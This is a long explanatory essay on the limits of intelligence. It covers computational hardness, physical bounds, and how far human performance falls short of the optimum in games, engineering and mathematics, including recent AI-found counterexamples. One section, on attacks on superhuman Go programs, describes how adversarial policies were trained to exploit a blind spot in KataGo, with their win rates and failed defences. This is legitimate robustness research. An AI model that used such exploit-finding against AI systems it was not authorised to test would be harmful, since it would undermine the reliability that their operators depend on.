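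P versus NP remains open. The exponential time hypothesis implies that P and NP are different, but refuting it doesn't imply that they are the same, since 3-SAT may still need much more than polynomial time. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that none of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release brought the question closer to an answer. Karl Herbst reports in *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026) that in November Anthropic released a proof for a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP.

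If P and NP differ, the resulting limits apply to people as well as AIs. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's observation that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem in polynomial time, as long as their imperfect methods were better than people's.

### Computational irreducibility

In 3-SAT, each guess is easy to check, and the difficulty comes from the number of possible guesses. Other processes involve no guessing, but there seems to be no faster way to find their outcome than to run every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls these processes computationally irreducible, and his standard examples are cellular automata.

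The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells whose colours are updated together in steps. In the automaton Wolfram called rule 30, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Starting from one black cell in a white row, the central cell is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and so on, with no obvious pattern. Wolfram's software Mathematica used rule 30 to generate random numbers.

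The obvious way to find the central cell's colour after a million steps is to apply the rule about a trillion times, once for each earlier cell that could affect the answer. In rule 90, by contrast, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. The resulting pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black, and a short calculation with binary digits gives the colour of any cell without running the process.

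If rule 30 is irreducible, a more intelligent agent cannot predict it much faster than anyone else, although an agent with a faster computer can. Wolfram suspects that this is true of most processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, because he thinks they all perform equally sophisticated computations. This conjecture may be as vulnerable as ETH was. In 2019 he offered prizes for answers to three questions about rule 30, including whether finding the nth colour of its central cell always takes at least about n steps.

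### Predicting a coarser picture

An agent may not need to know the colour of every cell. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for simple rules that govern coarser descriptions of cellular automata.

One of their examples is rule 146, which produces irregular patterns from a random starting row. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The row can be divided into blocks of three cells, with a block called full if all three are black. Checking the possible cases shows that three adjacent cells can all be black only if they and the cell on each side were black one step before. A block can therefore be full only if it and both neighbouring blocks were full three steps before.

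The full blocks therefore follow a much simpler rule: a block stays full only if it and its two neighbours are full. An agent can find out whether a block will be full after 300 steps without running the process, just by checking whether that block and the 100 blocks on each side are full at the start.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 simplest cellular automata. These included rule 110, which can perform any computation a computer can and so has no general shortcut at the level of individual cells. They found none for rule 30 with the small blocks they tried.

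However, a predictable description may leave out everything of interest. If each cell in rule 146 is equally likely to start black or white, only one block in 512 is full after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. The coarse rule soon predicts only that no blocks are full, and nothing about the complicated pattern inside them. Gas pressure is a more useful coarse description because engineers care about the pressure, not the path of each molecule. Irreducibility limits an agent only when the details it cannot predict affect its goal.

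Wolfram takes a similar view of AI in science. In a 2024 essay on whether AI can solve science, he argued that it can't solve everything, because the only way to find the outcome of an irreducible process is to run it. But he also argued that every irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, which are features that can be predicted by a shortcut. Science has always worked by finding such pockets, and he expects AI to help find more. When he trained small neural networks to predict cellular automata, they predicted simple behaviour well but got the details of complicated behaviour wrong.

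Wolfram's argument shows that the search for shortcuts never ends, but it leaves open how much smarter agents would gain by continuing it. If the undiscovered pockets of reducibility include ways to predict which drugs are toxic, for example, finding them would be very valuable. But the pockets could also all be as uninformative as the full blocks of rule 146, even if there are infinitely many of them.

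### Limits that hold for any agent

Some limits have been proven unconditionally. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If someone had written such a predictor, another programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping otherwise. The predictor would be wrong about this program, however intelligent the predictor's author was.

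Rice's theorem extends this to essentially every question about what a program computes. But both theorems concern methods that must work for all programs. Computational Complexity notes that people understand most well-designed programs, and proofs like the one for the seL4 kernel are possible because its developers wrote the kernel with a proof in mind.

Specific questions can also be out of reach. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the greatest number of steps that a simple computer with n internal states can take before stopping, starting with a blank memory. In 2016, Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that no agent can prove the value of BB(8000) from the standard axioms of mathematics, assuming those axioms are consistent. According to Aaronson, a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements had lowered the 8000 to 230 by October 2026. An agent could adopt stronger axioms, but it would need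 some reason to trust them.

Mathematicians have also proved some lower bounds on running time. An algorithm that sorts 1,000 items only by comparing pairs needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, because fewer cannot distinguish all the possible orders. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most 8,977, so even a much smarter agent could not reduce the worst case by more than about 5% using comparisons alone. But if the items are numbers, an algorithm can sometimes use their values directly and avoid comparisons altogether. Like the rules of logical chess, the bound limits only agents that have to stay within its assumptions.

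In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein also proved that perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size takes exponential time. This doesn't imply that perfect play on the usual 8-by-8 board is out of reach, and it doesn't prevent programs from beating every human player. Researchers have no comparably strong bounds for problems in NP, so they rely on conjectures like ETH.

Most encryption is a limit of this conditional kind. It is secure only if certain problems, such as factoring very large numbers, are hard for typical inputs, and even a proof that P and NP differ would not establish that. The one-time pad is an exception. It combines a message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted message reveals nothing about the original except its maximum length, so an eavesdropper gains nothing from being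 smarter, as long as the two parties exchange the key safely.

The ETH refutation does not threaten encryption, because the formulas that describe real ciphers are far below Szeider's thresholds. Two other AI results, both by Claude Mythos and described in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), are more relevant. One is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, that was weakened by using fewer rounds of scrambling. Aaronson noticed that OpenAI's October release contained no cryptography, and heard from his sources that AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their latest models could break important systems.

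An agent that wants to read a secret may not need to break the cipher. Branwen points to the US National Security Agency, whose leaked documents describe methods that don't require a faster way to factor numbers: intercepting computers in the mail to implant hardware, tapping private cables between data centres, and obtaining keys through legal orders.

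## Measuring the gap between human and best possible performance

The proof that no comparison method can beat merge sort by more than about 5% on 1,000 items also measures headroom. For some tasks, mathematicians or programmers have worked out the best possible result, so we can compare human performance with it directly. For others, nobody knows the optimum, but a theorem or a law of physics limits it, and the headroom is at most the gap between human performance and that limit. If the only comparison available is a machine that does better than people, the headroom is at least the machine's lead, because somebody may build a better machine.

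Suppose h is the best human score, m the best machine's score, b the best possible score and u a proved upper bound. If the machine beats people, then h ≤ m ≤ b ≤ u, and so

m − h ≤ b − h ≤ u − h.

When a machine's score equals the upper bound on performance, the machine has reached the optimum, and the gap between human and best possible performance is exactly the upper bound minus the human score. Otherwise, the gap could be anywhere from the machine's score minus the human score to the upper bound minus the human score. A poor human score alone doesn't show how high the best possible score is, since that can be low too, as AI Impacts argued about chaotic systems.

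### Games with a known answer

Competent people play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and the best checkers players came close to perfect play. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that neither side in checkers can force a win from the standard starting position. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost fewer than ten serious games in about 45 years.

In 2015 Michael Bowling's team, also at Alberta, essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. A perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from their program, Cepheus. An earlier Alberta program, Polaris, narrowly beat professionals in 2008 but was still far from perfect. Researchers later calculated that a perfect opponent could have won more than a fifth of a big blind per hand from it, compared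 with three-quarters from a player who folds every hand.

A perfect strategy in such games guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, but it doesn't necessarily win the most from a weak one. A poker professional who notices that a beginner never bluffs can exploit this, while Cepheus plays the same way against everybody. An agent that already plays perfectly in this sense may therefore still gain by studying its opponents.

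With a Rubik's cube, the headroom depends on whether performance is measured by reliability or by number of moves. As Grace noted, people are already about as reliable as machines, but they use more moves than they need. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and colleagues showed that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, counting a half turn as one move. Speed solvers typically use 50 to 60. The optimum averages about 18, and the best competitors need only a few more than that when they have an hour to find a short solution, so most of the gap at speed comes from lack of time to think.

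### Distances to a proved bound

Psychologists have given people small travelling salesman problems, asking them to draw the shortest tour they can through a few dozen dots by eye. Their tours are typically within about 10% of the shortest. A computer can find the shortest tour at this size and prove that no other is shorter, so even a perfect solver could shorten a careful person's tour by at most a few per cent, and a hasty person's by perhaps 10%.

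Companies planning vehicle routes under deadlines can be further from the optimum than people looking for the shortest route through a set of dots. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's automated programming system found routes for the logistics firm FM Logistic that were 10.4% more efficient than its previous, heavily optimised ones. If this means 10.4% less driving, the old routes were at least 11.6% longer than necessary. Nobody has published a bound on how far the new routes are from the optimum, so they may also be longer than necessary.

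For engines that turn heat into work, physics supplies the bound. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out that no engine can convert a larger fraction of its heat than

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. A modern gas turbine burns fuel at about 1,600°C, or 1,873 kelvin. If the surroundings are at 15°C, or 288 kelvin, the limit is about 85%. The best power stations, which use the turbine's exhaust to drive a second engine, reach about 64%. However intelligent its designer, an engine working between these temperatures can therefore get at most a third more electricity from the same fuel.

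The real headroom is smaller, because an engine reaches the Carnot limit only by running infinitely slowly. But the limit applies only to heat engines. A fuel cell makes electricity without first turning the fuel's energy into heat, so a designer can avoid the limit by choosing a different machine. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* lists Carnot's limit among the laws that would constrain a superintelligence as much as they constrain people, and therefore predicts that its energy technology would look familiar. That is plausible for power stations, where the best designs already reach three-quarters of the efficiency the limit allows.

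Computing is much further from its bound. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which allows at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, so efficiency could improve roughly three million times. A computer that never erased anything could in principle be even more efficient.

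### Chess and Go against better machines

Nobody has solved chess, so the strongest programs give only a lower bound on the best possible performance. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, calculated from game results. CNRS News reports that a player rated 100 points above an opponent has about a 64% chance of winning, and one rated 500 points higher has about a 95% chance. It also warns that Elo doesn't take into account the quality of the moves.

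Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2882, the highest any person has reached. Kenneth Regan's seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025), imply a rating in the 3600s for the program Stockfish 17. The gap is at least about 700 points, which gives Carlsen an expected score below 2%. The figure is rough because people and programs now rarely play each other, and their rating scales have drifted apart.

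Regan also estimates how far Stockfish is from perfect play. He thinks it plausible that the best programs, on ordinary hardware with plenty of time and a little randomness in their choices, could score at least 25% against any opponent. If so, no player could be rated above the 3800s, because a 25% score corresponds to a gap of about 200 Elo points. He considers 3500 to 4000 a reasonable range for perfect play. His earlier estimate, in University at Buffalo's *Truth From Zero?*, was no higher than 3500 or 3600, which Stockfish has since passed. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the ceiling at about 4000, arguing that chess is a draw and a strong enough program can always hold it.

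These estimates are extrapolations, not measurements. Regan extended the relationship between rating and average error in human games down to zero error and got ratings from about 3200 to more than 4600, depending on the data. He considers his method unreliable above 3100.

Draws also make the remaining gap look small, so a program rated 200 points below a perfect player can still make a great many mistakes. If chess is a draw with perfect play, a program that lost half its games to a perfect player and drew the rest would score 25% and be rated only about 190 points lower. A program that lost one game in ten and drew the rest would score 45% and be rated only about 35 points lower.

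Go has almost no draws, and Go programs kept improving by large margins after they surpassed people. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The next year a new program, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0, and DeepMind rated it about 1,450 Elo points higher. An estimate of the room for improvement beyond human play based on the 2016 match would have been far too low. In 2018 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost to the program Fine Art even though he started with two extra stones on the board.

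### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

None of these victories shows that the programs are close to perfect. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

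The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo failed to detect the danger. Examining more positions per move helped KataGo only partly. It still lost 72% of its games against the attacker when it examined ten million positions per move.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional who plays it normally. A single rating scale can't represent this cycle, since it has to put one of them on top. Human experts have also learned the attacker's trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

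Wang and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than against a perfect player. A perfect player that took each colour equally often would win at least half its games against anyone. KataGo won fewer than 3% against this attacker. In the worst case, then, it was about as far from perfect as a player can be, although it was far better than any person in ordinary games.

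*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trap to its training, and the improved program no longer lost to the original attacker. But a new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. Another attacker, which used a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

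The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacking program looked for weaknesses in a defending program, which then trained against them. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, then won 81% of games at a lower search setting. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a different type did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

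The attacks give reason to doubt that Stockfish would score 25% against every possible opponent, since Regan's claim includes opponents built to exploit Stockfish. They also complicate the idea of a single gap between people and the optimum. A novice can learn to defend against the ring in minutes, so on this one feature of Go, people were ahead of the machine that set the minimum.

### Faster programs and better algorithms

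In engineering, the size of the gap depends heavily on which human work is used as the baseline. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) made a simple program for multiplying two large matrices, or grids of numbers, roughly 60,000 times as fast on the same computer. MIT lecture slides give the steps for a later run of the experiment. The first version, written in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow, took 21,042 seconds, or nearly six hours. Rewriting it in C cut this to 1,156 seconds, and changing the order of the loops cut it to 178. Using all the processor's cores, dividing the work to suit its memory and adding special instructions cut it to 0.39 seconds, 53,292 times as fast as the Python version.

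Intel's library, which specialists had written for such chips, took 0.41 seconds. The headroom was enormous relative to a beginner's program, but about 5% relative to the best existing human work. The final version ran at 42% of the chip's maximum speed, so nobody could make it more than 2.4 times as fast without reducing the number of arithmetic operations. According to the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, further gains from software, algorithms and hardware design are expected to be substantial but uneven, with diminishing returns.

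An algorithm that needs fewer operations would get past that limit. Finding such algorithms was one goal of the system introduced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an evolutionary algorithm that uses language models, instead of random mutation, to propose changes to each program. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

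The saving is 2%, but it compounds because a large matrix can be split into smaller blocks repeatedly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the running time as about n^2.792 for matrices of size n, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. It also reports that AlphaEvolve matched the record for 38 of 54 matrix sizes, beat it for 14, and did worse for the other two. Across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

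One of those problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of AI agents building on each other's work later reached 604. Yang and colleagues used another AI system to set records in 19 higher dimensions, improving each previous record by at most about 1%.

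These percentages can't show how much of the gap remains, because nobody knows the optimum. In 11 dimensions the best proved upper bound is 868, so there could be room for anywhere from 0 to 264 more spheres. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve was not set up to prove strong upper bounds. AlphaEvolve could therefore raise the minimum estimate of the gap between human and best possible performance, but not lower the maximum.

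Matrix multiplication is a rare case where researchers have both improved the best known method and proved a limit on how far their usual approach can go. Let ω be the exponent in the running time n^ω of the fastest possible method for multiplying very large n × n matrices. Progress had almost stopped by 1990, when the best upper bound on ω was 2.376. By 2024 the bound had fallen by less than 0.005, to 2.371339, and Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) called the recent gains fairly modest. *Matrix Multiplication*, a catalogue entry on the problem, records a proof that broad versions of the usual method can never bring the bound below about 2.3078.

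Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind lowered the bound on the exponent to 2.371177 in August 2026, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that no method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can have a smaller exponent, though a method that works directly on the numbers' binary digits might. The long slowdown before these results reflected the limit of one technique, although it had looked like the approach to a more general limit. The August bound was still 0.12 above the lowest exponent that arithmetic methods can achieve.

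### The same gap in different units

The table below summarizes these cases. For power stations and chips, the human level and the best known level are the same because people built the best existing machines.

| Task | Human level | Best known level | Bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Draw | Draw | Draw | Listing every game |
| Checkers | Tinsley: fewer than ten losses in about 45 years | Never loses | Draw | Schaeffer's team |
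| Heads-up limit hold'em | Professionals narrowly lost to Polaris | Loses under 0.001 big blinds per hand to a perfect player | Loses nothing to a perfect player | Bowling's team |
| Rubik's cube, hardest positions | 50–60 moves at speed | 20 moves | 20 moves | Rokicki and colleagues |
| Tour of a few dozen points | Up to about 10% too long | Shortest tour | Shortest tour | Psychology experiments; exact solvers |
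| Chess | 2882 | 3600s | Unproved estimates of 3500–4000 | University at Buffalo; Friedel |
| Go | Ke Jie lost with two extra stones | Superhuman, but loses over 97% of games to one attacker | Unknown | Wang and colleagues |
| Gas-fired power station | About 64% efficient | About 64% | About 85% | Carnot's formula |
| Operations per joule | 10¹³ | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁹, if the chip erases bits | Davidson and colleagues |
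| Multiplying two large matrices on one computer | 0.41 seconds (Intel's library) | 0.39 seconds | 0.16 seconds with the standard method | MIT |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2.371339 | 2.25 | 2.25 for arithmetic methods | Computational Complexity |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 592 | 604 | 868 | Yang and colleagues |

The rows can't be ranked by size, because the apparent size of a gap depends on the unit. A percentage also depends on whether it counts successes or failures. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve helped an AI model for electricity grids find workable solutions to 88% of problems, up from 14%. Successes rose about sixfold and failures fell about sevenfold. If a later version reached 99%, successes would rise by only an eighth, but failures would fall by a factor of 12. An operator who has to deal with each failure by hand would care more about the drop in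 failures.

Ratings measure how often one player beats another, and a tiny but consistent difference in quality can decide most games. Ratings also have no fixed relation to anything outside the game. The 700-point gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is huge in chess, but nobody can convert it into pawns, let alone dollars, without further assumptions.

How much money a percentage improvement saves depends on the scale of the activity. FM Logistic's 10.4% improvement saved just over 15,000 kilometres of driving a year, or about $30,000 if a kilometre costs about $2. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. For every $10 billion worth of computing, 0.7% is $70 million, over 2,000 times FM Logistic's estimated saving.

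### How far AI itself could improve

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, applied this kind of measurement to AI by estimating how much "effective compute" could grow before reaching physical limits. Software improvements count as extra hardware in this measure, so halving the number of operations needed for the same result doubles effective compute.

Their estimate for software starts from the human brain. They assume that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful in both, AI training is 100,000 times less efficient than a brain. They then multiply by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹² for ways to improve on the brain. For example, people spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution produced the brain's design through blind search. The combined factor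 is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, with a midpoint of 10¹³.

They assume that chips could improve 200-fold with existing technology and about a million-fold in total before reaching Landauer's limit. They base the possible growth in the number of chips on the energy available to run them. They estimate that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times, which together would allow a 300,000-fold increase. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion.

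| What improves | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software only | About 10¹³ |
| Software and chip design | About 10¹⁹ |
| Software, chip design and chip production on Earth | About 10²⁴ |
| The same, using all the Sun's energy | About 10³³ |

Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note and deliberately leave out human constraints, such as regulation. The energy figures rest on physics, as long as the computers erase bits, but no proved bound supports the software figure. The brain is a better machine in the sense used above, so it sets a minimum, but only if the estimate of 10²⁴ operations is right and a brain's operations are worth about as much as a computer's. The further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹² is a judgement, and it accounts for more than half of the 13 orders of magnitude.

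Even if the software figure is right, effective compute is an input to performance, not a measure of it. If an agent searched blindly among options with normally distributed values, going from a million samples to 10¹⁹ would raise the best one from 4.9 to about 9.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the values instead followed the Pareto distribution with a = 2, the same increase in samples would make the best option about three million times as good. So the same technical headroom could bring modest or vast gains, depending on the domain.

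### From technical headroom to practical gains

AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the software used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but total training time fell by only 1%. These figures imply that this piece took up roughly 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up another widely used routine by as much as 32.5%, but the overall saving again depends on how much of the total time that routine takes up.

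*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* generalises from such limits, noting that AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and did not transform how people play. It argues that an AI asked to make paperclips would mostly repeat familiar advice about good equipment, cheap metal and large factories. The essay calculates that AlphaZero, rated about 3500, would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen, because a missing pawn is equivalent to losing about 200 rating points.

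The paperclip example is convincing, but people have been refining the manufacture of paperclips for more than a century, so there was probably little room left for improvement. The queen calculation is less convincing because it assumes that losing each further pawn weakens a player as much as losing the first, and that the program plays as if its opponent were perfect. A version of the chess program Leela trained to play without a queen has since beaten grandmasters in fast games by setting problems that people find hard. One reader of the essay also objected that a superhuman player's advantage grows with the richness of the game, from tic-tac-toe to chess to Go, so chess may be a poor guide to richer domains.

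Counting only savings can also understate a gain, because people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. If computing needed a millionth of the energy, the savings on current use could not exceed today's electricity bills, but people would also run calculations that are too expensive now. Someone in 1971 who valued cheaper transistors only by the savings on existing computers would have left out personal computers, mobile phones and the Internet.

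## Recent tests in mathematics, forecasting and persuasion

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They expected both tasks to leave almost no room for improvement on human performance.

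Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason was irreducible error. Some outcomes depend on so many accidents that even the best possible forecaster will often be wrong, and they thought skilled people were already close to that limit. They also thought that games mislead people, because speed rarely matters as much outside a constrained domain. According to Prospect, they expect AI to stay bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as revolutions. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, tried to base the prediction on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but that theorem limits human forecasters too, so it can't show that a program won't beat them.

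The prediction is somewhat open to interpretation because Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading someone. It is still worth testing because they made it before most of the evidence came in. The prediction doesn't mention mathematics, but mathematics is a test of the essay's broader claim that there are few real-world cognitive tasks where human limitations are serious enough for AI to leave people far behind, as it has in chess.

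### The unit distance conjecture

Suppose someone draws n points on a sheet of paper and wants as many pairs as possible to be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has almost 2n.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed that shrinking the grid by the right amount puts more pairs of points exactly one unit apart. If neighbouring points are 1 cm apart, a point far from the edges has 16 others at a distance of √65 cm, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes one unit gives about 8n pairs. Larger grids allow distances that occur more often, and the number of pairs grows as n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c.

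The extra term in this exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. Mathematicians had proved only that the exponent couldn't exceed 4/3, but according to OpenAI, the prevailing belief was that square grids were essentially optimal. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, gave a simplified version of the proof. The points of Erdős's grid can be treated as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of more complicated number systems, in which each number corresponds to a point with f complex coordinates. The construction then works as follows:

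1. Choose a number system with many "unit steps", which are numbers whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate.
2. Take all the points within a fixed distance of the centre. Adding a unit step to a point a little further in always leads to another point in the set.
3. Keep only one coordinate of each point. A complex number is a point on a flat sheet, and two points that differ by a unit step are still one unit apart.

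There are about A^f points, and each has about B^f others one unit away, where A and B are constants above 1. With n points in total, each therefore has about n^(ln B/ln A) such neighbours. This exponent is positive and stays the same as n grows, so the conjecture is false. A theorem from the 1960s proves that suitable number systems exist for larger and larger f.

The improvement was tiny at first. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so it guarantees more pairs than Erdős's grid only when the number of points exceeds roughly e^(e^(10³⁷)). Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that people substantially improved the result within weeks.

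### How people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, says that to find the construction, a good human mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the grid to other number systems, and know the right part of number theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

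The most natural generalisation also looks unpromising. Will Sawin, one of Bloom's co-authors, showed that taking more and more points from any one of these number systems gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The improvement appears only with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Another co-author, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using such a sequence, but found it intimidating because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

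Melanie Matchett Wood believes that mathematicians with the same expertise as her co-authors would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. She adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Her belief is a guess about something that didn't happen, and, as Tsimerman also warns, people who have just read a solution tend to overestimate how easy it was to find.

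Timothy Gowers, who also contributed to the paper, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities. An agent that can try a thousand times as many ideas therefore needs about ten fewer bits of hints. For the unit distance proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is only one bit, although Gowers had never thought of doing so. He guesses that the proof needs few hints compared with the best human proofs in the field.

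Experts understood the proof quickly. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, soon convinced himself that it was correct, and the simplified version is only a few pages long. Sawin noticed that one prime number could replace the many that the model had used. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later, people adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. People had therefore overlooked the construction, but they could recognise it as good once they saw it. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

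### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return just as many, each given by a polynomial such as x²y + 3z. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the function stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. If this determinant is never zero, nearby points always have different outputs. The conjecture was that distant points must then have different outputs too, so that another polynomial function could undo the first. Mathematicians had tried to prove this since 1939, and several published proofs had turned out to be wrong.

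In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample with three variables. Writing p for 1 + xy, its three outputs are:

- p³z + y²p(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xp²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all have the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check these three outputs by hand in a few minutes.

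According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual social media post. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that other independent checks appeared on the day of the announcement, and that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question.

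Finding the counterexample was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The Jacobian determinant of a function like this could have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. Three polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so Tao considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the example by brute force.

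Tao's post, published a day after the announcement, also gives a geometric explanation. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into one linear factor and a quadratic. These three different inputs give the same product. A slight change to the product changes each factor only slightly, so it remains clear which linear factor was the separate one. Nearby inputs therefore have different outputs, while some distant ones share an output. Surprisingly, a suitable slice of the space of these factor pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

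Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which terms appear in the counterexample but still consider its coefficients unexplained. Tao's derivation produces the coefficients, so the main open question is why the calculation works out so neatly. As with the unit distance proof, experts could follow the idea almost immediately, and it used mathematics they already knew.

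### Counting the solved problems

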